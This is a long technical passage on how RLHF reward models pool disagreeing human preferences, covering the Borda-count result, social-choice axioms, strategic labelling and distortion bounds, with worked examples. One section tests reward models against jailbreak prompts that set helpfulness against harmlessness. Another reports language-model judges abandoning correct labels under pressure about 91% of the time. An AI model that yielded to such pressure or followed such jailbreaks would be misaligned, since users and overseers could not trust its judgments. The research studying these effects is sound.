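The most obvious $z$ is the labeller's identity, since engineers usually pool labels anonymously. Another is the instruction the labeller followed. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains some comparisons by people who picked the more helpful answer and others by people who picked the less harmful one, and the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't show which is which. Unrecorded circumstances, such as the day of the week, also count, as does random error. If $z$ adds bell-curve noise to each answer's value, the result is Thurstone's formula. In each case, $z$ affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, whereas the fourth premise concerns things the labeller cannot see.

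Engineers have usually treated all disagreement between judges as error, so it matters how much of it actually is error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided, meaning that people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

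The researchers then read samples of the pairs that had divided the labellers to find out why they disagreed. Length played a part in about 40% of cases. In roughly 20%, the prompt was ambiguous. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer described what such a server does while the other imitated its command line. Factual and other errors played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the labellers, and agreed only moderately among themselves about them. But a difference of taste is a much better explanation than carelessness when two people disagree about a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the same simple question.

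### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to labels with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that needs only a little calculus.

Start with the Bradley-Terry loss for one prompt, with every pair of answers compared equally often. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted win rate minus the observed one, as in the lease example. Raising the reward $r(a)$ of one answer changes its predicted win rate against every other answer, so its slope is proportional to

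$$\sum_{b \ne a} \big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - p(a,b)\big].$$

At the best fit this slope is zero for every answer, because otherwise a small change to $r(a)$ would lower the loss. Each answer's predicted wins therefore add up to its observed wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

Now let every answer also "play" itself and score half a win, which adds the same amount to both sides. With $n$ answers, the average predicted win rate of an answer with reward $t$ is

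$$F(t) = \frac1n \sum_{b} \sigma\big(t - r(b)\big).$$

The function $F(t)$ is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$. Since $F(r(a))$ equals the observed average win rate of $a$, the fitted rewards rank answers by average win rate, which is the Borda order.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and observed wins back to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. All three assumed that the formula was true, but the proof works without that assumption, so the matching also holds when the formula is false.

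The proof assumes that engineers draw pairs uniformly, that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that labels are unlimited. It also assumes that a best fit exists, which fails if one answer always wins, because that answer's best reward is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large rewards and show that the order of the answers stays the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

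### Students who need a grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. The company behind the chatbot asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

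Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 from seeing the information, because it wastes their time. The other 20% gain 10, because it tells them how they could afford college. The information helps on average, with a mean gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20% of the labels favour it, so the fitted gap is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the reward model ranks the answer with the information lower.

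With a weak KL penalty, this gap can lead the trained policy to almost never mention the grant. If the reference policy mentions it half the time, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 raises the odds against mentioning it to about a million to one.

Noisy choices make the gap smaller but do not reverse it. If each customer chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, nearly all the low-income students pick the information, and 27% of the others pick it by mistake. The information is then chosen in 41.5% of comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of −0.34.

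The labels don't record how much the students gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its percentile in each hidden context's ranking, averaged over all contexts, so a student's top answer counts the same whether it is worth 10 or 10,000. If customers had instead given each answer a number equal to its true value to them, ordinary least-squares regression would have recovered the average of 1.2. The next section discusses whether a chatbot should follow the average or the Borda count.

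### When the Borda order matches the average

Hidden context does not always cause this problem. Each answer's value is its average plus a deviation that depends on $z$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that the fitted order matches the order of the averages if the deviations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, and a mild technical condition holds. Of two answers, the one with the higher average is then more likely to be preferred over any given rival, so it also has the higher Borda count.

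Tired labellers satisfy this condition if they misjudge every answer by a random amount of about the same size. The grant example doesn't satisfy it, because the information is worth 8.8 more than its average to a fifth of the customers and 2.2 less to the rest, while the alternative is worth the same to everyone. Errors of judgment may often roughly meet the condition, but differences in what people need seldom do, because some answers matter much more to some people than to others.

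A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far the two orders can differ. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth $a$ to everyone, while the rest were worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability. The average value was therefore $a$ for every option. But an option of 0.9 won only half of its comparisons, the same as an option of 0.4, so the Borda count ranked them equally. The researchers' reward model closely followed the Borda count.

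The trouble can arise even when most people prefer the better option, as another of their examples shows. Recast as recipes, the example has 60% of people valuing a curry at 10 and the rest valuing it at 0. A pasta dish is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and toast is worth 2 to everyone.

| Recipe | Average value | Wins against the others | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
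| Curry | 6 | 60% (pasta), 60% (toast) | 60% | 1.03 |
| Pasta | 2.8 | 40% (curry), 90% (toast) | 65% | 1.17 |
| Toast | 2 | 40% (curry), 10% (pasta) | 25% | 0 |

In every pair, most people choose the recipe with the higher average value. The reward model still ranks pasta first, because pasta beats toast by a wide margin.

### How practice departs from the theorem

Pasta's lead depends on how often engineers include toast in the comparisons. If they draw some recipes more often than others, the proof still holds, but the Borda count becomes the average win rate against the recipes they draw. Pasta comes first only if toast makes up more than a quarter of the draws. Below that, curry comes first, even with the same preferences and unlimited labels.

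In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this could happen with realistic preferences. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda order changed for 20% of the questions, and the top option changed for 136 of them. In half of the cases where the order could change, shifting 23% of the draws from some options to others was enough to change it. The 20% is only a rough guide, because survey answers are not judgments of chatbot text and the values came from a choice formula, but it suggests that the dependence is common.

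In chatbot training, a language model usually writes the answers to be compared, so what it tends to write affects which answers each one is compared with. Halpern and colleagues point out that one substantive answer can appear in many paraphrases. This has the same effect as sampling the same answer repeatedly, and can change the scores of unrelated answers. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

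Engineers also often replace several labels for a pair with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule to what Halpern and colleagues identify as the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Curry beats both rivals, so it would now come first. In the grant example, taking the majority would turn 80% support for leaving out the information into 100%.

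Real reward models also can't give every answer its own score. For example, a model might be able to judge lease summaries only by length. If everyone prefers a two-page summary to a one-page one, and either to a ten-page one, the best fit gives length a negative weight, because the comparisons with the ten-page summary involve much larger differences in length. The model then scores the one-page summary above the two-page one, against a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that this kind of failure can occur for a wide range of losses when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A large network has far more flexible features, so such stark cases should be rarer, but the Borda theorem cannot rule them out.

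The theorem thus describes what a reward model would learn under ideal conditions. Actual reward models deviate from this by an amount that depends on the network and the data, and there is no reason to expect the deviations to be biased toward the average.

### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

A better algorithm would not solve the grant problem. If the low-income students gained 2 from the information instead of 10, the average would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and leaving it out would be better. But the labels would be the same, with 20% in favour. Any algorithm that is given only the labels must produce the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method that learns from such comparisons can always recover the order of the averages (Theorem 3.4).

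In earlier examples, noise in one person's choices made the sizes of their rewards identifiable, but it does not reveal the average reward in a mixed population. Suppose customers choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. If a fifth of them gain 10 from the information and the others lose 1, they favour it 41.5% of the time, and the average reward is 1.2. They favour it equally often if every customer loses 0.34, which makes the average −0.34. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average cannot be recovered under any continuous choice formula if the labels are anonymous and there are at least two kinds of people.

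Recording which labels came from the same person does help. Suppose every customer answers the same question twice, with independent errors. If everyone loses 0.34, about 17% will choose the information both times. In the mixed population, about 26% will, because the low-income students choose it every time. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, and then correct direct preference optimisation for that variation. The two labels can be on different questions, as long as the same person gave both. The correction is approximate, but in their simulations it moved the trained policy closer to the one that maximises average reward.

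They also found an exact method, which requires a label from every kind of person on every pair. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a unanimous panel favours $a$ over $b$ equal the exponential of the sum of the members' reward gaps. For a panel of one low-income student and four others, the sum is 10 − 4 = 6, so when the panel is unanimous, the odds are 403 to 1 that it favours the grant information. But it is unanimous only about once in 190 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three kinds of people, any loss function of this type that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the panel disagrees. They suggest learning a separate reward model for each kind of person and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing which kind each person belongs to.

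Halpern and colleagues also list results showing that two comparisons per person, or choices of the best of three answers, are enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences under certain conditions on how preferences vary.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid pooling. Their reward model takes a few of one person's choices as input and predicts that person's next choice. They prove that it can remain wrong about people unlike those in its training data, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times fixes this. However, the proof is about a very simple network with a single layer of linear attention. If one person's choices follow the formula, unlimited labels determine that person's reward gaps, so the failure seems to come more from how this network processes the labels than from a lack of information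 in them.

### Why labellers might misreport

If a reward model works like a voting rule, labellers can try to vote tactically. Suppose 60% of them prefer an answer in bullet points to one in paragraphs, 40% prefer the reverse, and everyone agrees that a third, garbled answer is worst. With honest labels, the bullet-point answer has a Borda count of 80% and the paragraph answer has 70%.

The minority can change this by claiming to prefer the garbled answer to the bullet points. The bullet points then win only 60% of their comparisons with the garbled answer, which lowers their Borda count to 60%. The paragraphs still have 70%, so they come first. They would also come first if only just over half of the minority lied. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count.

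Other ways of combining labels have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn a reward function for each labeller and then look for a policy that serves them all. It proves that labellers can gain by lying under two such methods, and that under one of them a single liar can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the liar overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, which shifts the policy toward the liar's preferences on features that people do care about.

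A method that never rewards labellers for lying must, by a classic theorem about voting, either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with $k$ labellers, such a method's worst-case average reward is at most $1/k$ of the best possible. Their alternative takes the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature, since exaggerating a weight from 3 to 300 does not move a median that is already below 3. This nearly removes the incentive to lie, but only if a policy can vary each feature's average level independently of the others.

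These theorems show what labellers could gain by misreporting, but neither work looked for labellers who do it. A contractor who labels hundreds of unrelated prompts for an hourly wage has little reason to misreport. Users who give feedback on a product they rely on, or an organised group with a political aim, have a stronger incentive.

### Scoring with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The range is meant to show how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context, and it should stay wide even with unlimited data.

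They built two versions. The *mean-and-variance* version gives each answer a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. To predict a comparison, it draws one score for each answer and sees which is higher, so the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The *categorical* version has ten evenly spaced scores and gives each answer a probability for each score. Engineers fit both, as usual, by making the observed labels as probable as possible.

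Comparisons can reveal the spread because a divisive answer has a different pattern of wins from an uncontroversial one with the same mean. Suppose a weak rival has a mean of −2 and a strong one a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An answer with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 beats the weak rival 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. An answer with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 beats them 65% and 35% of the time. Both answers win half of their comparisons overall, so an ordinary reward model could not distinguish them.

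This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the extra information comes from assumptions about the shape of the scores and from the assumption that the two scores in a comparison are independent. The independence assumption is often false, since a real labeller brings the same tastes and instructions to both answers.

### A test with helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the two parts of HH-RLHF, with the labelling instruction as the hidden context. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward model could infer the instruction from the prompt. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human labellers, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's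 researchers had.

They trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. For each distributional model they computed the *explained variance*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers' average scores rather than from the spread around each average. The mean-and-variance model's explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 for both together. The categorical model's was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

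Both versions thus detected the mixing without being given any information about it. But the categorical version gave a value of 0.53 for the pure harmlessness data, the same value the mean-and-variance version gave for the mixture. A low value is therefore hard to interpret without a pure dataset for comparison, which an engineer with only the mixed data would not have.

The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Some work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, such as a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The researchers collected 187 pairs of existing chatbot answers to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often its scores matched human labellers' judgments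 of which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
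| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "cautious" rows rank answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, because it is very helpful but also dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −5.0 and the refusal's is −1.3, so the cautious rule ranks the refusal higher.

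The improvement came entirely from this rule. When the researchers used the mean instead, both distributional versions preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary reward model did. With the cautious rule, the categorical version preferred the harmful answer in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 percentage points lower. The mean-and-variance version differed from the ordinary model by only 9 pairs, which could be chance.

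The researchers tested only how the reward models scored responses. They did not train a chatbot with any of these models, so the results do not show that such a chatbot would resist jailbreaks.

A rule that avoids divisive answers protects people from dangerous ones, but it also withholds answers that only a minority needs, a drawback the jailbreak test could not reveal. The grant information is worth −1 to most customers and 10 to the rest. Its value at the 1st percentile is therefore −1, below the 0 for leaving it out, so a rule that compares answers at that percentile would omit it.

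### Looking for hidden context in the labels

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models mostly fail to detect pairs of answers that labellers disagree about. One model, trained on combined labels to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed and still 1.34 points apart when labellers strongly preferred different answers. Bradley-Terry models showed the same pattern, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

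Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they then trained reward models that give a distribution of scores, using every annotator's label for each pair. Given one pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, these models were 16 percentage points more likely to rank the first as more contested.

The usual quality check, how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels, detects wrong labels poorly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Random errors like these shrink the fitted gaps but keep their sign, as in the earlier example of labellers who tossed a coin. The small model's average gap halved once 16% of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33%. Swaps concentrated on the closest pairs did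 much more damage than random ones.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices, but in 200 trials the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to object in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. This is evidence that asking labellers to justify their answers will not reveal whether the recorded label is right. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice and people may simply have trusted the page.

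Replacing people with AI judges would not remove hidden context. Wu accurately told 13 language models which answer they had chosen, then pressured them to switch. The median model switched about 91% of the time, so its final label depended on the conversation as well as on the answers.

### Changes in a labeller's state

Hidden context can also vary within one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what happens if labellers' judgments change under sustained stress, for example after hours of reading about violence or self-harm. They suspect that distressed labellers might favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over answers that move on to practical advice.

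Labellers often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material, so such shifts could all push their judgments in one direction instead of acting like random noise. Suppose people are split evenly between two answers, and that stress affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Support for that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap from 0 to 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

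More labels would not remove this shift. Checking whether labellers agree would not reveal it if they had all shifted together. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same people would not reveal it either.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose auditing the labelling records, using timestamps and labeller identities to look for preferences that drift during a working session or after a run of distressing prompts. Drift that remained after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the model being judged would support the hypothesis, and stable preferences would count against it. To establish a cause, researchers would need to control the conditions in which people label, which raises ethical problems if it means distressing them.

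Outsiders rarely have such records, so the proposal also includes an audit of chatbots' answers. It would give each chatbot 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how early and how strongly the answers offer emotional support. If warmth rises only on the distressing prompts, the hypothesis explains the result better than a general preference for a friendly tone does. But a company could also have deliberately made its chatbot comforting, so this audit could not identify the cause.

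Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet collected data. Their evidence that labelling work is stressful comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material. They acknowledge little direct evidence exists about the people who compare chatbot answers. The 20% and the 15 points are illustrations, and nobody has measured either.

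## Whether the pooled reward serves the people who were asked

When labellers want different things, fitting one reward to all their labels works like an election under the Borda count. Voting theorists have long had tests for how elections treat voters, and some have now applied those tests to reward models.

Suppose five people help train a chatbot that picks a colour for a poster. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green.

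Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all their comparisons gives red a reward of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. If the reference policy picks each colour equally often, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 produces a chatbot that picks red about 95% of the time.

Voting theorists judge a rule by *axioms*, which are properties that they think any acceptable rule should have. Two of them matter most here:

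- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards should produce that ranking. For the poster it is blue, red, green, so the reward model fails.
- *Unanimity*, also called Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, it should get the higher reward. All five people prefer red to green, and the reward model agrees.

A reward model that can give each answer any score always satisfies unanimity. If everyone ranks red above green, then everyone who prefers green to some third colour also prefers red to it, so red has the higher average win rate.

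Red is not obviously the wrong choice. Nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and mention the standard complaint that it therefore favours bland ones. Suppose the two people value red at 1 and blue at 0, and the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9. Red then has an average value of 0.94 and blue 0.6. If the three value red at only 0.1, all five rankings stay the same, but red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better.

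### How pooling can overrule everyone

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score texts that nobody has compared. It therefore relies on features of the text and can overrule a unanimous preference, as in the earlier example of summaries scored only by length. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can happen even if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the same features, so that the reward model could represent any one labeller perfectly. The reward model can also violate majority consistency.

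The following example is adapted from theirs. Each answer has two features, its length in hundreds of words and a clarity score. Eighty percent of labellers rank answers by length plus clarity, and the other 20% always prefer the shorter answer. The trimmed answer is the short answer with a redundant word removed.

| Answer | Length | Clarity | Rank for the 80% | Rank for the 20% | Fitted reward |
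|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Trimmed | 0.99 | 1.015 | 3 | 1 | −0.002 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the trimmed answer to the short one, but the reward model ranks the short one higher. Its best-fitting weights are 0.72 for length and 0.36 for clarity. The two groups disagree about all the other pairs, and most of the loss comes from those pairs. The trimmed and short answers have such similar features that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

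A gap of 0.002 would hardly affect training either. The weights could do more harm on answers that nobody has compared. If a rewrite cut 100 words from an answer and raised its clarity by 1.5, every labeller would prefer the rewrite, but its reward would be 0.18 lower than the original's. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the original over the rewrite by about six.

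The problem can still occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can fail even if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable cap on its parameters. For each size of model, they construct a dataset on which unanimity fails. The proof does not establish how often this would happen with ordinary data.

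Unanimity is also rare among large groups of people. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. We would expect an answer that is better on all three to get the higher reward.

### Repairing the fit

One possible fix is to fit the reward to the majority's choice on each pair instead of to individual votes. Ge and colleagues show that this can satisfy majority consistency, but they prove that any linear rule of this kind that uses only majority preferences must sometimes violate unanimity. They designed another rule that satisfies both axioms by building a ranking from majority preferences without overruling unanimous ones. This rule does not use the usual method of minimising a loss.

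Hollender and Kraiczy change the data but keep the same loss. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. Longer arrows have more influence on the fit, as do directions in which many arrows point. They prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity if all the arrows have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two voters differ. Engineers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each arrow before computing the loss. In the example above, rescaling alone changes the weights to about 0.4 for length and 2.4 for clarity, and the trimmed answer then scores higher than the short one. Balancing the directions is harder because engineers may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

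Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can still fail after this repair, although Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the repair as securing that too. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If two groups differ, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first entirely when it has 51% of the votes and the second entirely when the first has 49%. A compromise would often be more sensible.

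### Cycles in pooled preferences

Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose three labellers rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If many labellers each ranked three answers at random, a majority cycle like this would arise about 9% of the time, and it would be more likely with more answers.

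Dong and colleagues use a cycle like this to study how many features a reward model should have. If the features do not distinguish A from C, the model must give both the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them when the true split is two to one. Adding a feature that separates them does not help, because no three rewards can reproduce the cycle. They divide the reward model's excess loss into an *embedding loss*, from distinctions that the features miss, and an *agreement cost*, from preferences that no single reward can fit. Adding features lowers the embedding loss, but it can also reveal more cycles and raise the agreement cost.

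In experiments on simulated preferences and on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. But extra features cannot by themselves raise the lowest achievable loss, because a reward model can assign them zero weight. In the three-answer cycle, the best fit has an excess loss of 0.057 per pair with or without the extra feature, which changes only how that loss is classified. The rise in the total with many features must therefore come from something else, such as limited data or restrictions on the fitted rewards. Cycles still limit what one reward can express, but they are not a good reason to use poorer features.

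### How much average value pooling can lose

The axioms record whether a reward model ranks options correctly by some standard, but not how much its mistakes cost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and define a method's *distortion* as

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method delivers}},$$

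taken for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could get a fifth of what was possible.

Each person has their own utilities $u$ and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, picking $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\eta$ sets how reliably people choose. At $\eta = 1$, someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best 73% of the time. At $\eta = 10$, they pick the worst about 5 times in 100,000. In the reward units used so far, $\eta$ is the gap between a person's best and worst possible answers.

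Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 at $\eta = 1$ and 5.00 at $\eta = 10$.

To see where the 5 comes from, suppose that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with any other at $\eta = 10$, the minority nearly always picks it, and the majority is almost indifferent and picks it 47.5% of the time. Overall, people pick it 50% of the time. The other answers also split evenly against each other, so the labels can't distinguish the special answer. Its average utility is 0.048, while each of the others has about 0.0095. If there are many answers, a method that has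 to guess will nearly always miss the special one and achieve about a fifth of the possible average utility.

The loss arises because the choice formula is curved. If the probability of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with its utility, average win rates would determine average utilities exactly. The curve is nearly straight when people are noisy, which is why the unavoidable loss is small at $\eta = 1$. When people are reliable, a strong preference raises the probability little more than a moderate one does. $D(\eta)$ is the curve's steepest slope divided by its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and $\eta$.

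### RLHF and Nash learning compared

Nash learning, the alternative that doesn't fit a reward, looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. For the poster, this policy always picks blue, because blue beats every other colour. In the cycle of A, B and C, it gives each answer a third of the time. Researchers train such policies by letting a model play against versions of itself.

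Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, $D(\eta)$. The proof compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average utility. The Nash policy must win at least half the time, and the curve of the choice formula limits how much lower its average utility can be when it does. The bound still holds when the Nash policy must stay near the reference policy, because the policy it is compared with must then stay near it too.

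This guarantee covers the worst case and does not make Nash learning better for every population. If the three people who prefer blue value red at 0.9, always picking blue gives an average of 0.6, while always picking red gives 0.94.

For RLHF, a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy makes a large difference.

| Method | Limit on KL divergence? | Distortion at $\eta=1$ | Distortion at $\eta=10$ | For large $\eta$ |
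|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | No | At least 1.08 | At least 5.0 | At least about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | With or without | 1.08 | 5.0 | About $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF | No | 1.08 to 1.17 | 5 to 25 | At least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ |
| RLHF | Yes | At least 1.08 | At least 100 | Can grow exponentially |

The figure of 100 comes from a version of Gölz and colleagues' construction in which 999 of every thousand people value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The remaining person values B at 1 and A and C at 0. Engineers draw C for nearly every comparison, and draw A and B only once each in 10,000 draws. The reference policy never writes C and writes A and B equally often.

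Nearly everything the reward model learns about A and B comes from how often they beat C. Both almost always lose. B wins about 10 times in 10,000, mostly because of the one person in a thousand, and A wins about 6 times. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although people would choose A 73% of the time in a direct comparison. A policy that can write A or B but not C settles on B, which gives an average utility of 0.001, when A would have given 0.1.

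If engineers also choose the two answers in a pair together, instead of drawing each one separately, the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited even at a fixed $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its choice of pairs could affect the ranking.

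### The defence of RLHF

Two replies argue that these results make RLHF look worse than it is. The first, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), by Xiao, Shi and others, starts from the fact that large datasets usually have one label per pair. As Dong and colleagues summarise its result, when a single person labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any answer that beats every other answer.

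This is because the Borda count ranks answers by their average win rate. If each pair has one label, an answer that beats every other has won all its comparisons, so no answer can have a higher average. If all the labels fit one ranking, the win rates follow that ranking too. The poster's problem arose because all five people voted on every pair, which let red's unanimous win over green outweigh its narrow loss to blue. A single label per pair does not record the margin of a win.

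This is a real defence against the charge that RLHF ignores the majority in its own data. But the "majority" on each pair is now the one person who labelled it. Suppose we pick one of the five people at random for each of the three pairs of colours. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. The reward model follows the labels whenever they fit a ranking, but it still puts red first slightly more often than blue. If a network is trained on thousands of similar choices and treats them alike, it pools the labels again, and the average win rates return to 70% for red and 60% for blue.

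The other reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential distortion to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the reference policy writes. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and its analysis covers a version of RLHF that clips rewards at a set limit. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the problem.

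*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* proves that in a representative case RLHF's distortion grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If no answer is more than 10 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ can be 2.3. For a factor of 1,000, it is 6.9. The loss thus grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, and a plain-language summary of the paper concludes that it is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most proportional to $\eta$, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor.

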